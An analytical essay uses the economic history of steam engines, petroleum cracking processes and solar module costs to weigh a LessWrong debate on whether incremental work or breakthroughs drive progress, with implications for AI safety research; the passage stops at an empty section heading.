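# Small Steps and Breakthroughs in Technology, and What Their Record Implies for AI Safety Research

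## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Technologies improve through incremental steps and breakthroughs. An incremental step refines one part of a design without changing its working principle. A breakthrough, which is rarer, is a new working principle or design that makes possible gains the old one could not reach. Economic historians have argued for decades about how the two are related. The question matters to researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because many of them work on small improvements to current methods. They might learn from the history of other technologies whether such work tends to be worthwhile.

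In February 2025 two of these researchers disagreed about it on the forum LessWrong. John Wentworth had posted a parable, *So You Want to Make Marginal Progress* (2025), in which seven friends plan a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles in the days before online maps. Alice takes on the bottleneck, meaning the hardest part of the problem, whose solution determines what the other parts must look like. In this case, she has to choose the main highway. This takes her a while, so the others start on other parts. One maps the stretch from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, near the coast. Another works southward from the parking lot, a third works northward from the hotel, and a fourth finds a gas station in Paso Robles. Then Alice chooses Interstate 5, which runs inland, and all four have wasted their time. The other two friends' work is still useful. One bought snacks, which are good on any route.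 The other noticed that only two easy passes lead through the mountains north of Los Angeles, and worked out the way to the hotel from both.

Wentworth's reasoning is that whoever solves the bottleneck may make the other parts harder, because redoing those parts is cheap by comparison. Whoever solves a side problem has no such freedom. Their solution has to fit whatever the bottleneck's solution turns out to be, and nobody knows that yet. A small contribution that fails this test is then worth nothing at all, rather than a little. (He addressed the lesson to "your research field", and owned up in a footnote that he meant AI safety.)

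Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that this assumes a field with one big central problem. In many fields, he wrote, most of the work makes small components slightly better, and the components combine without much trouble. His main example was making AI systems more capable. One group can improve the training data, another the network's architecture and another the code that runs on the chips, and the gains mostly multiply. He also named medicine, mechanical engineering, education, SAT solving (the search for values that make a logical formula true) and computer chess. He granted that in every field on his list, a new paradigm (a new set of shared methods and assumptions) had at some point made much of the earlier work obsolete.

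Wentworth's answer was that fields basically always have a big central problem, and that in the fields where small steps dominate, deep learning among them, people have already solved it. Small pieces are all that remains. Greenblatt came back with the observation that many people in deep learning had failed to notice they were past the central problem, and that some may not have noticed yet. If so, a field can be past its bottleneck without knowing it, and a bet on an existing paradigm that doesn't obviously suffice may be reasonable. (They also disagree about whether a new paradigm will reach AI safety before handover, the point at which people pass most of the research to AI systems.)

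As it stands, Wentworth's answer is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a field advancing by small steps has already solved its central problem and that a stuck field has not. A curator who recommended the post made a related complaint, that it had not really argued how far any given field resembles the parable, which the curator considered an important question. The answer can be tested only if someone names a particular technology's central problem and when it was solved, then compares the gains before and after that date.

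Greenblatt's list needs the same treatment. A mechanical engineer in the discussion objected to its entry for mechanical engineering. When engineers design something new, such as a surgical robot, the bottleneck is usually working out the requirements (which tools, what range of motion), and if those are wrong, even the best design will be wrong. In standardised branches such as heating and ventilation, engineers know the requirements well, and the many small things matter most. Greenblatt's entry may well be right about the standardised branches but wrong about new kinds of design.

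### Three claims that people run together

Anyone who cites the history of technology in favour of small steps could mean any of these:

1. Most work is incremental.
2. Most of the measured gain comes from small steps.
3. Small steps suffice without a breakthrough.

Greenblatt's reply asserts the first claim. Wentworth can accept the first two, since on his account small steps work well once the central problem is solved, but the third contradicts him.

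Economic historians use Joel Mokyr's distinction between microinventions and macroinventions. *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2021) quotes his description of microinventions as "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques" and of a macroinvention as containing "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent". Microinventions take place inside a technological paradigm and a macroinvention is close to the start of a new one, so the two terms correspond fairly well to incremental steps and breakthroughs.

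The claim that most work is incremental is close to a truism. According to *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (Meisenzahl and Mokyr, 2012), Britain had tens of thousands of skilled mechanics, millwrights and instrument makers in that period, and a few dozen major inventors. Many of the workmen only built and ran machines, but their ranks also supplied what Meisenzahl and Mokyr call tweakers, who debugged and adapted other people's inventions. A head count can't show who produced the gains. That requires measurements within a single industry. John Enos made such measurements for petroleum refining and found that most of the productivity growth came in the improvement stage.

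Whether small steps suffice is the hardest of the three questions to test, because it depends on what would have happened without breakthroughs. Meisenzahl and Mokyr think they do not suffice. They argue that Europe had sophisticated artisan economies from the late Middle Ages onward, so if tinkering by artisans could have produced an industrial revolution, it could have happened well before the late eighteenth century. Without a change of paradigm, they write, a series of microinventions was bound to run into diminishing returns. This is suggestive, but much besides the supply of big ideas changed in those centuries, and the historians they are answering, Hilaire-Pérez and Berg, believe that imitation and improvement among artisans could have sustained itself. Meisenzahl and Mokyr are equally firm that great inventors without skilled people around them produce curiosities, as Leonardo did.

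Mokyr still holds the view about diminishing returns. In his Nobel lecture, which the blog Conversable Economist excerpted in 2026, he used the old image of low-hanging fruit, which gets scarcer unless new understanding of nature supplies ladders to reach higher. On this view, small steps can improve a technology only up to a limit, and a breakthrough raises that limit. This is more useful than the bare claim that breakthroughs matter, because it predicts that gains within one design will slow down and that a new design will restart them.

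Nuvolari and colleagues tried to test the distinction statistically. They scored all 13,070 English patents granted from 1700 to 1850, combining how often the technical and legal literature of the time mentioned each patent, how often modern reference books on the history of technology mention it, and how many biographical dictionaries include its inventor. Patents in the top tail of the scores counted as macroinventions. These did not cluster in time, which fits Mokyr's view that they owe a lot to luck. Microinventions did cluster, and they came after the major breakthroughs. Wentworth would predict this order. But the index measures renown, and later writers pay attention to inventions that other people went on to improve, so some of that order may come from the method. The index also covers only patented inventions, and it has no figures for how much each one cut a cost or raised an output,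 so it can't be used to work out what part of the gain came from small steps.

### Log share

To divide up a gain one needs a unit. Suppose the cost of some product falls from 100 to 1. One step cuts it tenfold, and ten other steps cut it by a factor of about 1.26 each. Ten factors of 1.26 multiply to ten, so the large step and the ten small ones did equal work in one obvious sense. Subtraction hides this:

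| When the tenfold step comes | Units it saves | Units the ten small steps save | Log share of the tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 9 | 50% |
| After five small steps | about 28 | about 71 | 50% |
| Last | 9 | 90 | 50% |

The two rows contain the same inventions in a different order. The breakthrough saves 90 of the 99 units if it comes first and 9 if it comes last. When it comes last, the first small step, from 100 to about 79, saves more than twice as much as the breakthrough.

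A step's log share does not depend on the order of the steps. If a step divides the cost by *r* and the whole improvement divides it by *R*, the step's log share is log *r* / log *R*. The tenfold step gets log 10 / log 100, or one half. Each of the ten small steps gets one twentieth, so together they get the other half. Steps that divide the cost by the same factor get equal shares, which suits a field where gains multiply, as Greenblatt says they do in AI.

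Log share is a fair test of whether most of the measured gain came from small steps, but a poor test of whether small steps are enough, where it can mislead in either direction.

It can give the breakthrough too little credit. Suppose the tenfold step came first, and the ten small steps all refined the new design. Suppose also that the old design had only three more small steps left in it, and would have stalled at a cost of about 50. Then the breakthrough made the difference between 50 and 1, which is 85% of the total gain on the log scale. Without the ten refinements, the cost would have stalled at 10, so they made a difference of 50%. The two figures add up to 135% because each contribution depends on the other, and no way of dividing the total avoids this.

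The cost curve can also overstate the contribution of small steps. Suppose ten small steps cut the cost of an old design from 100 to 10, and then a new design that uses none of them arrives at a cost of 1. By this measure, the small steps and the new design each get half the credit, because each cut the cost tenfold. Yet the new design would have reached 1 even if nobody had improved the old one. The small steps were still worth having in the meantime, because people bought the cheaper product.

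So a cost curve alone won't settle the argument between Wentworth and Greenblatt. One also needs to know how much further the old design could have improved, and how many of its improvements people carried over to the new one. For most technologies, finding this out means reading engineering history, and the answers will be less precise than the log shares.

### Metric, starting date and what counts as one step

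Even the log share depends on the metric, and two reasonable metrics can rank the same advances in opposite order. Suppose 10% of patients survive a disease. One treatment raises survival to 50%, and a later one raises it to 90%. Measured by survival, the first treatment was a fivefold gain and the second a 1.8-fold gain, so the first has a log share of 73%. Measured by deaths, which fall from 90% to 50% and then to 10%, the first treatment's log share is 27% and the second's is 73%.

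The usual metrics barely capture some gains. In a 2002 passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2011), Mokyr warned that output and productivity figures almost entirely miss the full economic impact of some of the most significant inventions of the past two centuries, partly because they deal badly with entirely new products. Meisenzahl and Mokyr list smallpox vaccination, the miner's safety lamp and food canning among famous advances that may have had almost no direct effect on growth rates. The log share also can't measure an invention that lets people do something for the first time, because the starting value is zero and there is no ratio to take the logarithm of. This biases the method against breakthroughs, since they are the steps most likely to create something new.

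The starting date matters as much. British productivity growth picked up from the early 1820s, and Nuvolari and colleagues report that historians now generally see this as the delayed effect of macroinventions from the second half of the eighteenth century, which took streams of microinventions to refine. Small steps therefore seem to account for nearly all the growth in a record that starts in 1820, because it leaves out the big inventions that a record starting in 1750 would include. In the example with the tenfold step first, small steps account for 100% of the gain in a series that begins just after that step. Wentworth's answer to Greenblatt is essentially an objection to the starting date, since he argues that looking at deep learning today means starting after the central problem.

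The mechanical engineer from the LessWrong discussion said that in any period of five years or so, one or a few large bottlenecks hold robotics back. When he wrote, these were mostly machine vision and batteries. Ten or fifteen years earlier it might have been processor latency or the power density of motors, and before that gearboxes, where there is now little left to improve. He couldn't decide whether the advances past these bottlenecks were small parts of one larger thing or large breakthroughs that accumulated over the years.

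Experts don't agree on what counts as one step, even for famous inventions. Mokyr gives water mills and the printing press as examples of macroinventions. *Beyond the Margin*, a review of his book in Reason, counts the telephone and the light bulb as microinventions. Meisenzahl and Mokyr loosened the definition of a macroinvention to include inventions with a major economic impact but no dramatic new insight, such as the spinning mule. Nuvolari and colleagues summarise a different account by the economic historian Robert Allen, in which the macroinventions of the Industrial Revolution stand out because they replaced expensive labour with capital and energy.

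More detailed records also tend to make any technology look more incremental. A historian with one price per decade would see the tenfold step above as a single jump. Another historian, with the workshop's notebooks, might find a prototype that halved the cost, followed by seven refinements of 1.26 times each. Those multiply to the same tenfold fall, but the breakthrough's log share drops from 50% to 15%.

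Surveys of many technologies get around some of this by counting discontinuities, which are jumps in a measured trend, and measuring each by the years of earlier progress it equals. Sorting steps by whether the working principle changed, rather than by size, is closer to what Wentworth and Greenblatt are arguing about. It also allows for breakthroughs that save nothing at first and incremental steps that save a lot. But somebody has to judge what the working principle was, usually long afterwards. One commenter on the parable suspected that "centrality" is mostly a storytelling device for making sense of past progress. That suspicion is hard to dismiss for any technology whose history people wrote after they knew which design had won.

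## Steam engines, 1712 to 1850

The steam engine is a good first case because, from the 1760s, its builders recorded how much work their engines got out of their coal. These figures don't depend on anyone's later view of which inventions mattered.

Mine owners wanted engines to pump out floodwater. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, built the first successful one in 1712. It had a large rocking beam with pump rods hanging from one end and a piston from the other. The weight of the rods pulled the piston up its cylinder, which filled with steam from a boiler. A valve then cut off the steam, and a jet of cold water inside the cylinder condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure drove the piston down and lifted the rods.

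The cold spray chilled the cylinder along with the steam. At the next stroke, fresh steam had to reheat the metal before it could do useful work, which wasted a lot of fuel. The waste hardly mattered at coal mines, but it did at the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, which had to bring their coal from Wales by sea.

Engineers measured an engine's fuel efficiency by its duty, the number of pounds of water it raised by one foot per bushel of coal. Most of the duty figures below come from Alessandro Nuvolari's *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (2004). They are a little rough, partly because a bushel is a volume. A bushel of Newcastle coal weighed 84 pounds, while one of the Welsh coal used in Cornwall weighed 94, so the figures overstate the efficiency of Cornish engines by about 12% relative to engines burning Newcastle coal.

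### Smeaton, Watt and high-pressure steam

For fifty years after 1712, builders mostly made Newcomen's engine cheaper and bigger, for example by casting the cylinders in iron instead of brass. In 1769 John Smeaton, a civil engineer, worked out the duty of fifteen engines around Newcastle. The average was 5.59 million, according to William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844). Smeaton built an experimental engine at his house and changed one part at a time. He used the results to draw up a table of the best proportions for an engine of any given power. An engine he built in 1772 reached a duty of 9.45 million.

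Smeaton's improvement was a clear incremental step, since he left the engine's working principle unchanged. The apparent gain of 69% comes from comparing one good engine with an average. Pole put the gain at 40 or 50%.

James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, also began with small steps. While repairing a model of a Newcomen engine, he tried a wooden cylinder and tried spraying in only as much cold water as was needed to condense the steam. He found that the engine could not both save fuel and give full power. Keeping the cylinder hot saved fuel, but some of the spray then boiled, because water boils at a low temperature in a vacuum, and the new steam spoiled the vacuum. Cooling the cylinder enough to give full power wasted fuel. Nuvolari concludes that no adjustment to Newcomen's design could have resolved this conflict. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam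 in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. His first full-scale engines followed in 1776, after John Wilkinson had devised a machine that bored cylinders more accurately. Watt's engines reached a duty of 18 million at first, and about 26 million once he had settled the design.

In this history, Watt's conflict comes closest to the central problem that Wentworth says every field has. But Watt solved it before people had run out of small improvements to the old design. He had his idea four years before Smeaton's survey, and Smeaton still found a large gain in the old design. Later, William Symington got about 17 million from an engine still driven by atmospheric pressure, compared with 20.5 and 22.2 million for two Watt engines in the same set of trials. He used a second, floating piston to confine the cold to the bottom of the cylinder, which is arguably Watt's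 idea in another form.

The next gains came from letting steam expand. If the inlet valve shuts early in the stroke, the steam in the cylinder keeps pushing the piston as it expands, so the engine gets more work from the same steam. The gain is small unless the steam starts at high pressure. Watt knew about expansion but wouldn't use high pressures because he feared boiler explosions.

Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, built a high-pressure engine around 1800 that had no condenser and released its used steam into the air. It was compact and cheap, but it burned about 25% more coal than Watt's engines, so its duty (the work done per unit of coal) was lower. He saved fuel in 1812 by combining high-pressure steam, an early cut-off and Watt's condenser in one engine at the Wheal Prosper mine. His rival Arthur Woolf used compounding, which passed the steam through two cylinders in turn.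 In 1825 another mine installed one engine of each kind to compare them. Both achieved a duty of about 42 million, and Cornish mines chose the single-cylinder engine because it cost less to build and maintain.

Engineers then spent two decades refining that design by raising the pressure, cutting off the steam earlier, enlarging the boilers and reducing heat loss. Pole found the changes so gradual that he could hardly say when they had happened or who had made them. By his figures, the improvements raised the duty of the best engines from 47 million in 1821 to over 100 million by 1844.

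### How much each stage contributed

| Stage | Duty in millions | Gain | Log share | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smeaton's proportions, 1772 | 5.59 to 9.45 | 1.7 times | 18% | Incremental |
| Watt's separate condenser, from 1776 | 9.45 to 18 | 1.9 times | 22% | Breakthrough |
| Watt's later refinements | 18 to 26 | 1.4 times | 13% | Incremental |
| High-pressure steam, to 1821 | 26 to 47 | 1.8 times | 21% | Disputed |
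| Cornish refinements, 1821 to 1844 | 47 to 100 | 2.1 times | 26% | Incremental |

The total gain was about eighteenfold over 75 years, or just under 4% a year. It took more than 130 years if counted from Newcomen's first engine. The undisputed small steps account for 57% of the gain on a log scale. If high-pressure steam also counts as incremental, the share rises to 78%.

There is a decent case for calling the Cornish engine a breakthrough, because of what it made possible, or an incremental step, if only the engine's layout counts. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, call the high-pressure expansive engine a "watershed", and a low-pressure engine could not have reached 47 million. But the Cornish engine was Watt's pumping engine run on higher-pressure steam, and Watt had already suggested expansion in his patent of 1769.

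The figure of 26 million for Watt is also doubtful. Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, quotes a Cornish chronicler named Lean, who wrote that Watt had only calculated the figure. He added that he could find no record of an engine achieving it. Other sources credit individual Watt engines with more than 30 million. If 20 million is nearer the truth, about nine percentage points move from Watt's refinements to high-pressure steam.

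A more serious problem is that the table mostly follows the best engines, and average engines improved differently. Newcomen engines in Cornwall averaged 7.1 million in 1779, seven years after Smeaton had shown how to get 9.45 million. Pole gives an average of 19.6 million for seventeen Watt engines there in 1793. The Cornish average was 28 million in 1821 and a little over 50 million by 1844. On a log scale, the change to Watt's engine accounts for 52% of this gain, the period of high-pressure steam for 18% and the later refinements for 30%. Smeaton's improvements are not a separate stage in these figures because many mines went straight from an unimproved Newcomen engine to one of Watt's. Small steps therefore produced most of the gain in the best engines, but perhaps not in the average engine that mine owners used.

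Both sets of figures understate the contribution of the big ideas. They start more than half a century after Newcomen built his first engine, so they leave out the gains from his invention. The Cornish refinements were all made to an engine that still had Watt's condenser, and many of them would have achieved much less without it.

### The Cornish engine reports

Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged Cornish mines a third of what their engines saved on coal. When the patent expired in 1800, the mines stopped ordering engines from them and then let the ones they had deteriorate. In 1811, one engine at the Dolcoath mine raised 13 million pounds of water one foot per bushel of coal, and two others raised only 8 million each.

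That year a group of mine managers hired one of their own, Joel Lean, to inspect the engines and publish the results every month. *Lean's Engine Reporter* listed each engine's duty and main technical features and described how its crew ran it. Anyone could see which designs performed best and copy them. By 1827 the three Dolcoath engines had reached duties of about 30, 35 and 45 million.

Robert Allen called this kind of arrangement collective invention. Rival firms freely tell each other about the design and performance of their equipment, and each makes small improvements to a common design. Nuvolari, in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001), gives three reasons why it took hold in Cornwall:

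- Nobody had a theory that could predict how a new engine would perform. Engineers could only extrapolate from existing ones, so more examples made for better guesses.
- Investors usually held shares in several mines, and gained when engines improved across the district.
- Mines hired engineers job by job, and a published record of high duty was good advertising.

Cornish engineers also largely stopped patenting. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4% in the period up to 1812 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, when its engineers were building the most efficient engines in the country. Trevithick didn't patent the Wheal Prosper engine, nor did Samuel Grose patent the insulation he used in the late 1820s to raise duty above 60 million, and soon above 80 million.

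It is harder to say how much of the gain the reports caused, because they began within a year or so of Trevithick's new engine and during a mining boom. The reports continued until 1904, but average duty declined gradually after the 1850s. Nuvolari links the decline to the recession in Cornish mining, since engineers tried out new ideas mainly when mines bought new engines. Publishing the figures also wasn't enough to change practice elsewhere. Lancashire's cotton mills kept using Watt's low-pressure engine until the 1840s, and the engineer William Fairbairn, who had argued for high pressure for years, blamed the manufacturers' fears and prejudices.

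The reports show that small steps add up quickly when many people work on one design and can measure the result. Lean's inspectors could settle most arguments by counting strokes and checking the coal bill, although engineers sometimes disputed the figures and demanded public trials.

### Did Watt's patent delay progress?

If Watt's patent held everyone else back, the slow progress before 1800 reflects the law more than how technologies improve. Boldrin and Levine (2008) argue that it did in *James Watt*, an excerpt from their book against patents and copyright. They write that fuel efficiency changed little while the patent was in force, then rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. They also blame Boulton and Watt for suppressing Jonathan Hornblower's compound engine, which they consider superior, and suggest that the patent delayed the Industrial Revolution by a decade or two. Nuvolari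 doesn't go that far, but he calls the patent's effect on innovation in steam "highly detrimental".

Boldrin and Levine first made the claim in a 2003 lecture. Selgin and Turner replied in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006) that it rested on a distorted summary of the record, and in *Watt, Again?* that the 2008 version still exaggerated the harm the patent did. Their *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011) argues that high-pressure steam came late partly because many people thought it too dangerous, and that the patent may even have hastened it by giving Trevithick a reason to invent around Watt. According to Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010), they have also argued that the law of the time didn't allow patents on general ideas. That argument is weakened by the fact that the courts upheld Watt's very broad patent in 1799. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's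 Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, used new archival material to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license.

The duty figures mostly support the critics of the delay story. The fivefold rise starts from 1810, when Cornish engines were in a poor state, so some of it was only recovery. Hornblower's engine did only about as well as Watt's, because compounding saves fuel only at pressures that nobody then used. If the patent had been the main obstacle, duty should have risen soon after 1800, but Cornish engines got worse for a decade. On the other side, the average Watt engine did no better in the 1790s than in its early years, and Trevithick and Woolf both brought out new engines within about four years of the patent's expiry. The patent probably held back experiments with designs for some years, but a delay of two decades seems too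 long.

### Theory came late

Science helped at the start. Newcomen's engine depended on seventeenth-century discoveries about atmospheric pressure, and Watt knew of experiments showing that water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops. But thermodynamics, the theory that explains how an engine turns heat into work, was developed after most of the improvement had been made.

Sadi Carnot published the first principles of the steam engine in 1824. In modern terms, he showed that no engine can turn more than a fraction (T₁ − T₀)/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₀ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With a condenser at 40°C, the limit is about 16% for steam at 100°C and 24% for steam at 140°C, roughly the temperature in a Cornish boiler. Higher pressure raises the limit because steam at higher pressure is hotter. Carnot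 ended his book by citing the 56 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal that one of Woolf's engines had already achieved. Working engineers took almost no notice of him.

The prevailing theory, that heat was an indestructible fluid, was misleading. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used it to argue that the Cornish duty figures broke the laws of nature and must be exaggerated. Rudolf Clausius corrected the theory in 1850, and William Rankine wrote it up for engineers in 1859, long after the best Cornish engines had passed a duty of 100 million. The corrected theory was more useful for later engines. In the 1850s John Elder, a close associate of Rankine, began building compound engines for ships, and as steam pressures rose, the two-cylinder design that Cornish engineers had dropped in 1825 became standard at sea.

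## Cost reductions in rayon, oil refining and solar panels

Duty measures how efficiently an engine uses fuel, but the cost of a manufactured product also depends on wages, materials, factory size and other factors. In the 1960s, two economists tried to work out what had reduced these costs.

The chemical company DuPont gave Samuel Hollander free access to thirty years of cost records from several of its plants for rayon, an artificial fibre made from plant cellulose. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), he estimated how much of the gain in efficiency came from technical change and how much from economies of scale, the savings a plant makes by being bigger. Technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the gain. But technical change can mean anything from a better valve to a new chemical process, so this result doesn't show how much small steps contributed. Figures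 from oil refining divide technical change more finely.

### Oil refining, 1913 to 1955

Much of a barrel of crude oil consists of molecules too heavy for motor fuel. Refiners crack these molecules, which means splitting them into smaller ones, to get more gasoline. John Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, traced nine cracking processes and gave detailed figures for four of them:

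- Burton (1913) heated oil under pressure in a vessel that the crew had to shut down every day or so for cleaning.
- Tube and Tank (1922) also relied on heat and pressure, but ran continuously.
- Houdry (1936) used a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Each vessel alternated between cracking oil and burning carbon off the catalyst.
- Fluid (1942) used a powdered catalyst and did the cracking and the burning in separate vessels, so neither had to stop.

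Enos split the history of each process into two phases. The first ran from the invention to the first commercial plant. In the second, the improvement phase, refiners built larger units, borrowed advances from other industries and got better at running the equipment. He then compared the inputs a process needed per 100,000 ton-miles of transport at the start and end of its improvement phase.

The first Burton plant needed 56 hours of labour for that much transport, and by 1922 improvements had cut this to 9.1. Tube and Tank started at 12.3 hours, more than the process it replaced, and reached 4.4 by 1938. Houdry started at 4.7 hours, again slightly more. Refiners adopted Tube and Tank anyway because it saved fuel and capital, and Houdry because it needed only a third as much fuel as Tube and Tank and made better gasoline. The Fluid process started at 0.8 hours and reached 0.4 by 1955.

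Enos's figures give the following log shares. A negative share means the new process needed more of an input than the previous process did.

| Stage | Labour | Fuel | Raw material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving Burton, 1913–22 | 37% | 24% | 35% |
| Change to Tube and Tank, 1922 | −6% | 8% | −4% |
| Improving Tube and Tank, 1922–38 | 21% | 13% | 40% |
| Change to Houdry, 1938 | −1% | 44% | −16% |
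| Houdry to Fluid, 1938–42 | 36% | −32% | 22% |
| Improving Fluid, 1942–55 | 14% | 43% | 23% |
| **All three improvement phases** | **72%** | **80%** | **98%** |

(The table leaves out capital because Enos gave it in current dollars, and by his own index construction costs more than quadrupled over the period.)

Over the whole period, labour per unit fell 140-fold, fuel about 13-fold and raw material about fourfold, and improvements to existing processes produced most of each saving. The true shares could be a little different because Enos had no figures for Houdry at the end of its improvement phase, so the row from Houdry to Fluid combines four years of small steps with the change of process. Enos concluded that improving processes had mattered as much as introducing them, and that inputs seemed to fall more when refiners improved a process than when they replaced it.

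This is good evidence that most of a measured gain can come from small steps. It is weaker evidence that refiners could have done without the new processes, since many of the small steps improved those processes. The Fluid process is the clearest example. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, it was no more profitable in 1942 than the processes already in use, and its potential emerged over the next fifty years through many improvements, none of which equalled the original idea. Judging the process by its first year's profits would therefore have given it no credit.

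If refiners had stayed with heat and pressure, and had kept saving labour on Tube and Tank at the same yearly rate after 1938 as before, the process would have needed about 1.5 hours by 1955, compared with 0.4 for the Fluid process. By this rough calculation, they would have made a bit less than half of the improvement they actually made after 1938, measured on a log scale. They might have made even less, because the calculation assumes that the savings would not have slowed down.

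Small improvements in refining had slowed before catalysts arrived. Labour per unit fell by about 18% a year while Burton was the leading process and by 6% a year under Tube and Tank, which used the same heat and pressure. The yearly saving in fuel dropped from about 7% to 2%. If Mokyr is right about diminishing returns, we should expect this slowdown, and then faster progress with catalysts. Fuel savings did speed up, to about 8% a year under the Fluid process, although much of this only brought fuel use back to the level already reached under Houdry. Savings in labour and raw material did not speed up. Labour use dropped sharply when the Fluid process came in, but small steps afterwards reduced it no faster than before.

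The figures also don't show any process reaching its limit. Enos dated the end of each improvement phase to the arrival of the next process, because refiners virtually stopped improving the old process once they had a better one. They might have been able to keep making small improvements to the old one for years.

Treating the introduction of a process as one large step is also a simplification. On average, nearly thirteen years passed between the invention behind a process and its first commercial plant. Standard Oil of New Jersey and its partners did most of the development of the Fluid process between 1938 and 1942, in a large cooperative programme to get around Houdry's patents. Much of that work must also have been small steps, but Enos's figures include all of it in the introduction.

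### Learning curves

Most industries have no record as detailed as this one. Economists and engineers often summarise their progress with a learning curve, in which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The cost after *X* units is *C*₁*X*⁻ᵇ, where *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, so each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. Hess (1985), in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, found that this cut is usually between 20% and 30%, within a range of 5% to 40%. At 20%, a tenfold fall in cost takes about ten doublings, so total production has to grow roughly a thousandfold.

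Smooth learning curves like these are consistent with small steps, and *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) derives similar curves from chance improvements to a product's separate components. But the curves only relate cost to production. They don't identify the individual steps or show that increased production lowered costs.

The cost of solar modules, commonly called panels, has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production since the 1970s. Researchers have attributed this to research, larger factories and practice on the production line. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) object that these researchers mostly looked for correlations, without modelling what changed in the technology itself.

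The correlation between total production and cost doesn't prove that production lowers cost. Suppose that a product gets 10% cheaper every year because of discoveries in another industry, and that total production happens to double every two years. The data will then fit a learning curve with a rate of 19%, even though production had no effect on cost. Lower costs can also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

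### Solar modules, 1980 to 2012

To get around this problem, Kavlak and colleagues started from the engineering of solar modules. A module consists of cells, each a thin wafer of silicon that turns sunlight into electricity. The cost of a module fell about 27-fold in 32 years, from $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

Their cost equation adds up three costs and divides the total by the power the module delivers:

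- Silicon, which depends on its price, the area of the wafers and how much silicon goes into each unit of area, including what the saw wastes.
- Other materials, such as glass and metal pastes, which depend on area.
- Labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, which cost less per module in a bigger factory. Doubling a factory's output cuts them by about 17%.

The power depends on the area of the wafers and on efficiency, the fraction of the sunlight's energy that comes out as electricity. Higher efficiency therefore reduces all three costs per watt. The equation also includes yield, the fraction of production that isn't faulty, because the cost of making faulty modules adds to the cost of each good one.

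All these variables changed at once, so the researchers needed a way to divide the savings among them. Between 1980 and 2001, for example, the cost of the silicon in a watt of capacity fell about 19-fold, from $10.88 to $0.56. The price of silicon fell 3.5-fold, the amount used per unit of area fell threefold, efficiency rose 1.6-fold and yield rose 1.15-fold, and these factors multiply to about 19. The researchers used the log share again, dividing the $10.32 saving in proportion to the logarithm of each factor. They attributed 42% of it to the price of silicon and 37% to silicon usage. They then did the same for each of the other two costs and added up the dollar amounts.

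The first three columns below come from their results. The last one weights the two periods by their log shares of the total fall.

| Variable | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012, in dollars | 1980–2012, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% | 19% |
| Non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% | 21% | 19% |
| Silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| Silicon usage | 15% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
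| Wafer area | 11% | 16% | 11% | 13% |
| Plant size | 8% | 36% | 11% | 19% |
| Yield | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% | −1% |

The cost of solar modules fell by $25 before 2001 and by only $3 afterwards, but the later drop was nearly fourfold and accounts for 40% of the improvement on a log scale. Bigger factories had most of their effect in those later years, so their share of the improvement rises from 11% when measured in dollars to 19% on a log scale.

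No variable in either column accounts for as much as a quarter of the fall in cost. Kavlak and colleagues think this spread may explain why the cost fell so steadily. The effects of the improvements mostly multiplied, as Greenblatt says they do in AI, but sometimes one improvement worked against another. For example, larger wafers can lower the yield.

The exact shares depend on the model. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the fall in cost up to 2001 to plant size, but Kavlak and colleagues attribute only 8% to it. Nemet assumed that all costs, including materials, fall as a factory grows, while Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for costs other than materials. The two studies agree that efficiency was a leading cause in those years, but such a large disagreement about plant size is a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

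### Research, scale and practice

Kavlak and colleagues then asked what had caused the variables to change. They attribute 59% of the fall in cost to public and private research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning-by-doing (improvement through repeated routine production). Most of the rest came from cheaper silicon before 2001, which they credit to the semiconductor industry. Until the mid-2000s, solar firms mostly used wafers that chip makers had rejected.

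The 59% for research includes small steps, because the researchers counted any change that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line as research. Thinner wafers and better coatings count, though neither changed how the cell worked. The 7% for learning-by-doing covers only what workers and managers learned by repeating the same tasks. The split is fairly coarse because it assigns whole variables to one cause. For example, all the gains in efficiency go to research and all the gains in yield go to learning-by-doing. The researchers tried other plausible assignments and found that the relative importance of the causes held up.

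The results partly support the learning curve. Producing more solar modules probably did make them cheaper, though a good part of the fall in cost would have had other causes. A growing market led firms to build bigger factories, gave them more practice and encouraged them to pay for research. If private firms did half of the research, as spending figures suggest, these effects produced about 60% of the fall in cost. If private research had achieved nothing, which the researchers consider unlikely, the figure would still be roughly a third.

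### Counting the innovations

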